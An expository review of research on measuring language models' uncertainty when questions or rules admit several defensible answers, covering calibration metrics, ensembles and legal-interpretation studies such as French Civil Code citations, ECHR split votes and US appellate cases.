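The argument for counting answers in text is that a model learns from text, so with unlimited training its answers should approach the frequencies there. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models do this. However, counts from two much larger text collections gave similar distributions, and allowing for error in the counts made the methods look worse.

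They tested three families of methods. *Consistency methods* measure how much a model's answers vary. Semantic entropy, the best known, groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. Maximum sentence probability uses only the most probable answer, and SAR gives more weight to the words that matter most to an answer's meaning. The researchers also included iterative prompting in this family, which checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one in the prompt. Its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. *Internal methods* train a probe, a small additional model, to predict epistemic uncertainty from the language model's activations. *Ensembles* compare the predictions of several models, and they did no better than chance on MAQA.

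The score is the probability that a method ranks a question with higher epistemic uncertainty above one with lower, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison set was TriviaQA, a quiz collection that lists one answer per question. These are the scores for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters:

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (several) |
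|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The other models, versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, show a similar pattern. Across all six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA and between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA. The higher scores on AmbigQA are due in large part to its many questions where one answer has nearly all the probability. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods ranked the cases backwards, as expected from the reversal described above.

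These models are small by current standards, but larger ones don't seem to solve the problem. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion version, but on MAQA it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't have the answers and its guesses vary, so high entropy coincides with ignorance. A larger model has the answers, so its entropy also reflects the question itself.

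They also conclude that activations contain nothing useful beyond p. This seems to me their least secure claim, since it rests on experiments alone. In the easier task of sorting high epistemic uncertainty from low, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.71 on the two ambiguous collections, which is weak but not negligible.

*MAQA* (2024), the paper that introduced the questions, had reached a more favourable conclusion, that entropy and consistency still estimate a model's uncertainty well when questions have several answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. In *MAQA*, models had to list all the valid answers in one response, so a well-informed model's responses would tend to vary little. The two papers also define failure differently. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question is never wrong, but its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is about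 2.2 if one gives each missing answer a probability of 0.01, as Tomov and colleagues do.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, find that uncertainty measures predict errors better on unambiguous questions, even when any valid answer counts as correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering, semantic entropy with Qwen3 14B scored 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA. They then trained a classifier on examples labelled as ambiguous or not, and used its output to decide how far to trust the entropy. The scores rose to 0.76 and 0.51, even though the classifier was only moderately good at recognising ambiguity. The gain came from the labels, which provide information that the model's probabilities don't contain. They also estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so even this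 standard test set includes questions with more than one valid answer.

### From factual questions to rules

None of these questions involves applying a rule. The correct answers in MAQA, such as "heat" and "fuel", are compatible with one another, but readers who disagree about the slow scooter think the other side is wrong.

A closer example is the AmbigQA question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. The answer is granite if the questioner means the continents and mafic rock if she means the ocean floor. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity, where a question has several interpretations, from a fully specified question with several valid answers. A rule with two readings resembles the question about the crust, but the questioner can explain what she meant, whereas the makers of the park rule may never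 have thought about slow electric scooters.

Nahum and colleagues also point out that different interpretations can lead to the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Likewise, the van has to stay out whether the rule is about quiet or about injuries. Because p* is a distribution over verdicts, its entropy for the van is zero, even though the rule has more than one reading.

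The proposition carries over fully, because it needs only a list of possible answers, here "violation" and "no violation", and a true distribution over them. The bounds for single-answer questions also carry over, so verdict entropy should be a fair sign of error in a set of only clear cases. The size of the drop in the scores and the method of estimating p* do not carry over. Counting how often Wikipedia calls a scooter a vehicle would not show how many informed readers think the park rule covers one. Estimating that share takes a panel, and a small panel gives a rough estimate. If 60% of all competent readers would answer "violation", exactly six members of a panel of ten would give that answer only about a quarter of the time.

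### Two meanings of one probability

Before there was a proof that one probability cannot separate the two, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers on language processing were using the same distribution for two purposes. Some read a model's probability as its confidence, the chance that its answer is correct. Others read it as a forecast of the share of annotators who would choose each label. If a model spreads its probability evenly, either all the answers are plausible or the prediction shouldn't be trusted, and the distribution doesn't show which.

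The usual explanations of calibration allow two meanings of a probability. In a common version, a model is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. The event may be that the model's answer is correct or that a person picks a certain label, and each meaning has its own measure.

Calibration to correctness concerns groups of predictions. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts N predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by the probability of the model's preferred answer, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin, acc, with the average probability, conf:

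ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If a model assigns 90% probability to its answer in each of a hundred cases and 90 of the answers are correct, those cases add nothing to its calibration error.

Calibration to people concerns one case at a time. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed a measure called the human distribution calibration error. It is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares:

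DistCE(x) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ(x) − p*ₖ(x)|

For the park cases, the model at 50/50 has a DistCE of 0.5 on the van and 0 on the scooter. The model at 95/5 has a DistCE of 0.05 on the van and 0.45 on the scooter. DistCE is therefore slightly higher for doubt about the van than for confidence about the contested scooter. The divergence was higher for confidence about the scooter, because it grows steeply when a model gives very little probability to a common verdict.

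Two sets of reports can have about the same ECE but different DistCE. Suppose a model gives 60% to "violation" for every report in two sets of a hundred. One set contains sixty clear violations and forty clear non-violations, so the model's verdict is correct sixty times and its ECE is 0. The other contains a hundred slow scooters, and readers split sixty to forty in favor of "violation" on each one. If the correct answer for each scooter is the verdict of a randomly chosen reader, the model is right about sixty times and its ECE is again about 0. The average DistCE is 0.48 for the clear cases and 0 for the scooters.

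Researchers usually take the majority's verdict as the correct answer, which puts the two measures in conflict. On the pile of scooters, the model always agrees with the majority but gives that verdict only 60% confidence, so its ECE is 0.40 even though its probabilities match the split among readers exactly. Giving "violation" 100% would lower its ECE to 0 but raise its DistCE to 0.40.

The 2022 paper found this effect in real data. A hundred people had judged each of about 1,500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An artificial classifier that reported the shares of the hundred votes had an average DistCE of 0, compared with 0.26 for RoBERTa, an ordinary trained model, but the artificial classifier's ECE was worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.14. A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence cut RoBERTa's ECE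 to 0.03 but its DistCE only to 0.22. The pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the effect would be smaller on a more ordinary mixture.

### Two outputs instead of one

In the 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues treat confidence as epistemic uncertainty and variation among people as aleatoric uncertainty, and they propose representing the two separately. The predictive distribution should forecast what people would answer. Ordinary training already pushes it toward this, though usually with only one person's label per item. But this training produces a single mapping from inputs to probabilities, which cannot represent uncertainty about the mapping itself.

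That doubt has to be estimated separately. Baan and colleagues suggest training another module to predict the model's errors, treating the model's parameters as uncertain too, or measuring how far a new input lies from the training data. For the slow scooter, such a system could report a 60/40 forecast with a low chance that the forecast is inaccurate, while for a van it had trouble classifying, it could report 50/50 with a high chance of inaccuracy.

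Forecasting people's verdicts requires scarce data. Few datasets have several careful annotations per item, nobody is sure how many are enough, and it is hard to tell a defensible minority verdict from a careless one. A single distribution can also misrepresent groups of people who interpret the rule differently, as wheelchair users and parents of small children might with the park rule.

Mukherjee and colleagues built a version of the two-output design. Their classifiers have an aleatoric output trained to match the entropy of the annotators' labels and an epistemic output trained to match the size of the model's own errors, and the two share no trainable parameters. Under standard methods, the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores was between 0.75 and 0.84 on five datasets. In the new design it was between 0.05 and 0.08. Part of the drop came from a training term that pushes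 the correlation down. Without that term, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.23 on one dataset, and on another, where annotators chose among many emotions, the aleatoric output did not track their disagreement.

Low correlation would not prove much, since two random numbers are also uncorrelated. A better test is whether the epistemic output still detects errors when the question is ambiguous. On MAQA, semantic entropy's error-detection score fell from 0.74 on the least ambiguous questions to 0.52 on the most ambiguous, while the epistemic output's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This result is consistent with the proposition of Tomov and colleagues, because neither output is a function of p.

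These were classifiers on top of a small, fixed text encoder, not chat models applying written policies, and they learned about ambiguity from examples where it had already been measured. To do the same for the park rule, somebody would first have to collect verdicts from several informed readers on many reports.

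## Clear cases doubted and contested cases decided with confidence

Two studies of court decisions come close to measuring how often a model makes these two errors, because they compare its probabilities with the verdicts of several experts. Other studies recorded how a model's answers vary but did not compare clear cases with contested ones.

### Disputed citations of the French Civil Code

French judges often apply an article of the Civil Code without giving its number, so a keyword search misses the judgment. One court applied Article 2274, which presumes good faith, without mentioning it when it wrote that a growing rent debt does not by itself prove a debtor's bad faith. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experts and models recognise such hidden citations. It pairs short passages from first-instance judgments with articles of the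 Code and asks whether each passage applies its article.

Two experts in French civil law independently judged 1,015 pairs and agreed on 66.6% of them. A third expert decided the 339 disputed pairs. The best model, an ensemble that combined four language models and learned from the experts' final labels, reached an F1 score of 0.70. (F1 combines the share of reported citations that are real with the share of real citations that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) The ensemble reported 66 false citations, judged by the final labels, and 45 of them, about two-thirds, were on disputed pairs. Nine individual classifiers showed the same tendency, which was statistically significant for seven of them.

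The ensemble was only slightly less confident on the disputed pairs than on the agreed ones. It gave at least 80% to one answer on 42% of the disputed pairs and 44% of the agreed ones. It was close to evenly split, between 40% and 60%, on 21% of the disputed pairs and 12% of the agreed ones.

In one disputed pair, the court called the copy of a credit offer a "beginning of proof in writing", a term from Article 1361. One expert thought the court had applied the article, and the other two thought the separate rules on consumer credit governed the case. The ensemble put the probability of a citation at 87%. In an agreed pair, a commercial lease had copied the wording of Article 606. Both experts saw that the court was quoting the lease and not applying the Code, but the ensemble still put the probability of a citation at 80%.

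For false positives, the title of the study is accurate. The full counts of errors are less kind to it:

| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 676 | 339 |
| Final label "yes" | 425 (63%) | 25 (7%) |
| False positives | 21 of 251 (8%) | 45 of 314 (14%) |
| Missed citations | 161 of 425 (38%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| All errors | 182 (27%) | 56 (17%) |
| Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.30 |

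The ensemble made more errors on the agreed pairs, mainly because it missed 161 citations that both experts had seen. For each type of error, its error rate was higher on the disputed pairs. Its overall error rate was lower on those pairs, however, because missed citations were the most common error and the disputed pairs contained few citations to miss.

The two-thirds figure should also be compared with the share of disputed pairs among those whose final label is "no", since false positives can occur only there. Disputed pairs make up a third of the data but 56% of the pairs labelled "no", because the third expert answered "no" to 92.6% of the disputes. Disputed pairs are therefore overrepresented among the ensemble's false positives, but the comparison is 68% against 56%, not 68% against 33%.

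The calibration error, the gap between a model's probabilities and the observed frequency of the labels, has the same weakness. A model that cannot tell one pair from another could assign every pair a 44% probability of "yes", because 44% of all the labels are "yes". Its calibration error would be 0.19 on the agreed pairs and 0.37 on the disputed ones, the same two-to-one ratio as the ensemble's.

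Scoring a two-to-one vote as "no" also inflates the error on disputed pairs. On those pairs, 36% of the three experts' votes were "yes", and the ensemble's average probability for "yes" was about 37%. The averages can match even when individual pairs do not. For the credit offer, the ensemble's probability was 87%, but only one of the three experts voted "yes".

The choice of pairs limits what we can conclude from the study about ordinary cases. Floro and colleagues kept only pairs that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had accepted as citations when told to answer "no" if in doubt. So every "no" in the data is a pair that a strong model had already gotten wrong. The filter probably removed few real citations, since the experts found none in a sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected.

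Agreement between the experts also doesn't guarantee that a case is clear. One expert answered "yes" to half the pairs and the other to two-thirds, and two people answering at random at those rates would agree half the time. Some of the agreed pairs are probably contested ones on which the experts gave the same answer by chance.

The ensemble also had less information than the experts, who could consult the whole judgment. It read only the article and a passage of a sentence or two, so some of its errors may come from missing facts. Floro and colleagues checked that text length and shared vocabulary did not explain the pattern, but say they cannot establish whether the remaining difficulty comes from legal ambiguity or from something they did not measure.

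With these reservations, both kinds of error appear in the data. The ensemble was at least 80% sure on two in five disputed pairs and close to 50% on one in eight agreed pairs. It also gave a probability below 20% to about 45 citations that both experts had recognised, a worse error that neither its own doubt nor disagreement between the experts explains.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

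The European Court of Human Rights publishes its votes, so the size of each disagreement is on record. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* collects the votes from about 11,000 cases. Each item in its dataset pairs a case with one article of the human-rights convention that the applicant says a state violated. About 7% of the 17,604 pairs had a split vote.

The model was LegalBERT, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on legal text. Models of this type classify text rather than write it and are far smaller than current chat models. The researchers trained LegalBERT on the earlier judgments and had it predict verdicts in cases from 2017 to 2019. Its F1 score, averaged over ten articles, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones. The test data had only 112 split pairs, and the score on them varied by several points between training runs.

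To measure how hard each case was for the model, the researchers also trained a copy that never saw the facts and could learn only how often violations occur. The full model did much better than the copy on unanimous pairs but, on average, slightly worse on split pairs. This measure therefore distinguished split votes from unanimous ones, but it did not correlate significantly with how evenly the judges split (−0.07). The splits did not vary much, since about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers were six to one.

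A low F1 score on split votes is not surprising, since the "correct" answer there is the verdict of a majority that may have been four to three. The score also doesn't show whether the model was confident. DistCE, the distance between the model's probabilities and the judges' votes, is more informative. It averaged 0.41 on split pairs, and on many of them the model put the probability of a violation close to 0 or 100%, which is good evidence that it was confident about contested cases.

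On unanimous pairs, DistCE averaged 0.25. For these pairs, DistCE is one minus the probability the model gave to the judges' verdict, so the model gave that verdict 75% on average. It might have given 75% every time, or been certain every time and wrong on a quarter of the pairs. Only the first would be doubt about clear cases, and both produce the same average.

The judges also had both sides' legal arguments, while LegalBERT had only a description of the facts and a list of the articles at issue. A second version of the model, trained on the judges' vote shares instead of the majority's verdict, barely improved the match on split pairs, from 0.41 to just under 0.41.

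### What temperature scaling did to the clear cases

The researchers then tried temperature scaling, the usual remedy for an overconfident model. It divides the log-odds of every prediction by one constant, the temperature, which they chose on a separate set of cases. The best temperature was about 5.5. A prediction of 95% has log-odds of ln(95/5), or 2.94, and dividing that by 5.5 gives 0.54, which is a probability of 63%.

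| | Unanimous pairs | Split pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| DistCE before scaling | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DistCE after scaling | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

By ECE, scaling nearly cured the model. By DistCE, it made the model worse overall, although it helped on the split pairs.

A simplified example shows how ECE can improve while DistCE gets worse. Suppose a model gives 95% to its own verdict in each of a hundred unanimous cases and is right in 78 of them. Its ECE is 0.17 and its DistCE is 0.25. If every prediction drops to 78%, the ECE falls to 0 because confidence now matches accuracy. But the DistCE rises to 0.34, because the predictions move away from the judges' verdict in the 78 cases the model had right and toward it in only 22. The model is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts,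 so its confidence can't be lowered only where it is wrong.

Scaling had the same effect on the human-rights cases. On a case that divided the judges four to three, moving from 95% to 63% brings a model close to the judges' 57%. On a unanimous case that the model had right, the same change lowers its confidence in a correct answer. Since 93% of the test pairs were unanimous, the added doubt about clear cases outweighed the improvement on contested ones. Scaling had slightly lowered DistCE in the previous section's sentence-pair experiment, but people disagreed about nearly every pair there.

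Anyone who chooses a model by its ECE should know that a low ECE doesn't show that the model is less confident on the cases where it should be. This model reached an ECE of 0.03 only by becoming less confident on every case. Scaling also leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, because it divides all the log-odds by the same number. An organisation that sends the least confident tenth of its verdicts to a human reviewer will therefore send the same tenth as before, and any contested cases missing from that tenth will still be missing.

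DistCE is also biased here, because on clear cases it rewards full confidence as long as the model is right more than half the time. In the example of the hundred unanimous cases, the model could lower its DistCE to 0.22 by giving 100% to every verdict, including the 22 wrong ones. This bias accounts for part of the rise in DistCE. A fair test of whether a model has learned to tell contested cases from clear ones should measure the two groups separately, as in the table, instead of relying on either overall average.

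### Twenty answers to one question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested chat models only on disputed cases, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed and wording meant not to hint at who had won. The researchers then asked each of three models from 2024 twenty times per case which party should prevail.

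Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. o1 changed its verdict on 28%, but was tested on only 50 questions. Claude therefore picked the same winner all twenty times on almost nine in ten of the questions, even though they had divided the judges.

Twenty identical verdicts on a contested case don't prove that the model was confident. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature of the three main models to 0, at which a model always takes its most probable next word. A model that leans 60 to 40 towards one party should then name that party every time, just like a model at 99 to 1. When verdicts do change, one cause they suggest is small numerical differences between servers, which can tip a near-tie. A changed verdict therefore suggests that the model was close to a tie at some point in its reasoning.

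A legal expert compared answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question. The model had weighed the arguments differently, and none of the analysis was unsound. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it wasn't. Competent readers might well disagree about how to apply that phrase.

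However, the models mostly wavered on different questions, so most of the instability was specific to each model. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. The questions did have some effect, since all three models were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 if their instability had been unrelated.

The experiment also had no unanimous cases for comparison, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's 43% is unusually high because the cases were contested, or whether it would have wavered as often on cases that every judge found easy. The study alone doesn't establish either error, but it does show that one model's uncertainty is a poor predictor of another's.

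### Whether a dissent marks a contested case

Both studies with judges treat a divided bench as the sign of a contested case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) explain this assumption in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, where they choose "hard" questions for their own experiment, some of them from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. They argue that appeal judges are competent and try to give the best answer, so a dissent means that competent experts reached different conclusions. A dissent fits the definition of a contested case better than most substitutes would, because an outsider cannot easily assemble another panel so well informed.

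But a dissent can also occur in a clear case. Suppose that each of seven judges, for some private reason, departs from an otherwise obvious answer once in a hundred votes. The court would then split on about 7% of its votes, the same share as in the human-rights data. Nationality is one documented reason. Legal scholars have found that the judge from the accused state dissents more often than colleagues when the court finds a violation.

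Stray votes of this kind can't explain all the splits. If one vote in a hundred were stray, 97% of the splits would be six to one. Only about 60% were, so a large part of the disagreement must have another source. A researcher looking for contested cases could therefore require at least two dissenters, though this would discard some contested cases along with the stray votes. This requirement can't be used on a three-judge panel, where two dissenters would be the majority.

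Unanimity is a weaker sign of a clear case, especially on small panels. The table shows how likely a panel is to be unanimous if its judges vote independently, for different splits of opinion among all competent judges.

| Division among competent judges | Three judges all agree | Seven judges all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 2% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 3% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 21% |
| 95/5 | 86% | 70% |

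If judges in general were evenly split on a case, a panel of three voting independently would still be unanimous one time in four. Real judges deliberate before they vote, which probably makes them agree more often than the table suggests. So a model that gave 60% in a case that three judges decided unanimously might be underconfident about a clear case, or it might have correctly estimated how judges in general would divide.

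A dissent also doesn't show what kind of disagreement the judges had, and a divided vote is a poor guide to how novel the legal question was. The human-rights court marks some of its decisions as "key cases", which often raise new and complex legal questions. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* found slightly less division in these cases than in the others, with an average vote entropy of 0.48 compared with 0.50. The paper suggests this is because the court prefers to highlight decisions on which its judges agreed.

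The judges' disagreement can also be a misleading sign for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, because the judges considered a full case with briefs and a record, while the models read a summary of around 660 words. The three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of their answers, but with the court on only 46% to 54%. One explanation the researchers offer is that the summary tilts some questions towards one side. If so, a question that was contested in court may be fairly clear in the summary, in which case a model that answers it the same way every time is not overconfident.

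A two-to-one judgment in a US appeals court also sets a precedent for similar disputes, much as the park committee's vote would for slow scooters. A reader who learned the law after the judgment may therefore have good reason to favor the winning side with confidence.

### Nine ways to ask

Polling people directly avoids some of these problems, because the researcher chooses the question and the size of the panel. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) compared fifteen models with human verdicts on 138 short insurance stories, each judged by about thirty people. This line of research grew partly out of a real dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work covered a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on that case, reported asking chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means.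 That question is about how ordinary speakers understand a word, so ordinary speakers are the competent interpreters.

Purushothama and colleagues worded the question about each story in nine ways for each model. Some versions changed only the order of the answer options, for example "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The facts and the policy wording stayed the same, so a consistent interpreter would reach the same verdict in all nine.

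This happened in 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with at least eight of nine verdicts matching on 68 of the 138 stories. Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached that level on two stories after instruction tuning, which is training to follow requests. Four of the forms, three of which included a negation or a request to disagree, produced about two-thirds of the minority verdicts. Even without those four forms, a model's verdicts matched on only about a third of the stories.

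Some models' answers barely depended on the story. One small Llama model answered "covered" to all 138 stories in the plain yes-or-no form, and another answered "not covered" to all 138. A model like that can therefore appear certain about both clear and contested cases.

GPT-4, asked in the yes-or-no form, matched people most closely. A straight line fitted to its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who answered "covered". But the line predicted an even split among people where GPT-4 favored "not covered" by 25 percentage points. After adjusting for that offset, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict on 83% of the stories, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

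The study does not report how confident the models were on stories that people found clear or on those that divided them, so it demonstrates neither error. It does raise a difficulty for any study that claims to demonstrate either one. A model may give "covered" a 90% probability when the question about a story takes one form and 40% when it takes another. Whether the researcher records confidence or doubt then depends partly on the form of the question, which has nothing to do with the policy or the facts.

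The scale of the inconsistency should be interpreted cautiously. The people who judged the stories didn't see the nine forms, so nobody knows how often they would have had trouble with questions such as "do you disagree that John is not covered". The models answered in a single word without reasoning first, and none was a reasoning model. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results may underestimate what models can do. The stories could still be used to test for the two errors directly, because about thirty people judged each one.

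### Easy questions and hard ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. Eleven models answered questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. Across all the tests, the stated probability averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On easier science questions and reading passages, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

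A hard question need not be contested, so this does not correspond to the clear van and the contested scooter. A logic puzzle has one answer, and everybody who works it out correctly will agree on it, so it is a clear case by the definition used here. Misplaced confidence about a puzzle is an ordinary mistake, not a failure to notice that the question is open.

One of the tests, *LifeEval*, comes closer. Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Skill cannot make the answer certain, but official life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The task resembles predicting how the next reader will decide a contested case, except that the true probabilities are known.

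With a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but not enough. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people. The simplest explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy measure of the chance of success, so it changes less than that chance does and is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

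The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 3, a small model without a reasoning mode, gave about the same confidence whatever the difficulty. Its stated confidence averaged 80%, while the actual probability averaged 53%. For five reasoning models, the averages were 53.5% and 54.2%. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. These results are encouraging for the newer reasoning models, and suggest that findings from LegalBERT or GPT-4 may not apply to them.

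In LifeEval, though, the wording of the question shows what makes it difficult, since "within one year" is a stricter margin than "within twenty". The park rule has the same wording for the van and the slow scooter, so a model that adjusts its confidence well to a stated margin may still report 95% confidence for both.

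## What disagreement among several interpreters shows

A user who gets 95% for "violation" on both the van and the slow scooter cannot tell from the figure which case is open to dispute. Giving the same report to several interpreters might help. They could be people, different language models, or one model given different instructions each time. Whether they agree is information that no single prediction contains, but what a disagreement means depends on what the interpreters represent.

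### Doubt within members and disagreement between them

Suppose a panel has M members, and member m has the predictive distribution pₘ. The panel's distribution, p̄, is the average of these. Its entropy always splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The average of H(pₘ) measures the doubt within members. The average divergence of the members from p̄ measures the disagreement between them, and is also called the mutual information between the verdict and the member who gives it. Suppose we draw a member at random and ask for a verdict. Our uncertainty about the verdict is H(p̄) if we don't know which member was drawn, and H(pₘ) if we know it was member m. The mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the member reduces our uncertainty.

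Here are three panels of four members each:

| Panel | Total, H(p̄) | Doubt within members | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain of "violation", two certain of "no violation" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| All four at 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two at 90/10, two at 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

If every panel member is certain, knowing which member is judging settles the verdict, but if every member is at 50/50, knowing this doesn't help. All three panels average 50/50, so a person who sees only the average can't tell them apart, just as you can't tell from one prediction why a model is unsure.

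### One quantity, two opposite names

Machine learning researchers often build a panel, called an ensemble, by training the same kind of model several times from different starting points. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why disagreement in an ensemble counts as epistemic. Training pushes every copy towards the true distribution, so copies that reach it give the same prediction, and any uncertainty left in that prediction comes from the case itself. Copies that don't reach it tend to give different predictions, so their disagreement is a sign of what they failed to learn.

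Training many copies of a large language model is expensive, so Hou and colleagues kept one model and varied the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", they have a model write clarifications, such as a note that the country is the US, and then answer the question under each one. A clear question needs no clarification, so they attribute disagreement among the answers to ambiguity and count it as *aleatoric* uncertainty. They use the doubt that remains under each clarification to estimate epistemic uncertainty, although they concede that this departs from the usual definition and assumes that ambiguity is the only aleatoric source. The formula is almost identical to the one for ensembles, except that "the corresponding uncertainties are swapped".

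*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* also treats disagreement as aleatoric. Its panel represents all "reasonable interpreters" of a rule, meaning those whose way of reading relies on the text, has some legal or practical support, and does not contradict itself. The paper uses the entropy of the panel's verdicts to approximate how ambiguous the rule is in a given case.

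| What the members are | What differs between them | Name for their disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model, trained separately | What each has learned | Epistemic |
| One model under different clarifications | The meaning of the question | Aleatoric |
| Reasonable interpreters of a rule | The reading of the rule | Aleatoric |

Suppose two members are certain that the scooter violates the rule and two are certain that it doesn't. The disagreement is 0.693 whatever causes the split. If the members are copies of one model, at least two of them have probably learned something wrong. If they apply different defensible readings, each may be right about what its reading requires, and the rule is unsettled.

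Researchers have used similar panels of models to estimate both epistemic uncertainty and the ambiguity of rules. Tomov and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of three models, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* used five models from the same three families to estimate the ambiguity of rules.

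### High disagreement with no error

Tomov and colleagues also prove that, however strongly an ensemble's members disagree, their average could have no epistemic uncertainty, because the true distribution could equal that average. In their example, each member gives probability one to a different answer, and the true distribution is uniform.

In the park example, the panel with two members certain of each answer has the same errors as the single model at 50/50. Its average is exactly right for an evenly contested scooter and off by 0.693 for the van. A panel of four members who are all at 50/50 also has these errors, even though its members agree.

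Only the panel's average has zero error. Each model is certain about a case on which half of all readers would disagree with it, so its own divergence from the readers is infinite. The panel predicts people's judgments well only because the models' mistakes cancel out, so an organisation that picked one of the four models to judge its reports would get none of that benefit.

The proposition causes no problem when every question has one correct answer. Disagreement can never exceed the entropy of the average, so strong disagreement means that the average is spread out, which is a real error when only one answer is correct. In Tomov and colleagues' experiments, ranking questions by ensemble disagreement scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, but only 0.58 to 0.60 on AmbigQA and about chance level on MAQA.

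### Fifty-six rules and two panels

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published to guide its Claude models and rewrote them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The cases were real conversations between people and chatbots, and the question in each was whether the chatbot's response complied with the rule.

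The researchers first gave all 56 rules and 1,000 conversations to five models, with no instructions on how to read a rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. However, one stray vote is enough to break a consensus of five. If each model departed at random from an obvious verdict 13% of the time, the panel would lack consensus in half of the conversations even if the rule were unambiguous.

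Another panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each case under twelve interpretive strategies. Most of them come from *Reading Law*, a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The strategies include keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words, following the rule's purpose, and treating any list in the rule as complete.

The panel of five models and the panel of twelve readings disagreed most over different rules. One rule requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The models lacked consensus on it in 94% of conversations, more than on any other rule, but it was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen changed its reading. The models lacked consensus on the rules about opposing torture and respecting freedom of thought in only 24% and 21% of conversations, but both were among the four rules on which the twelve readings disagreed most.

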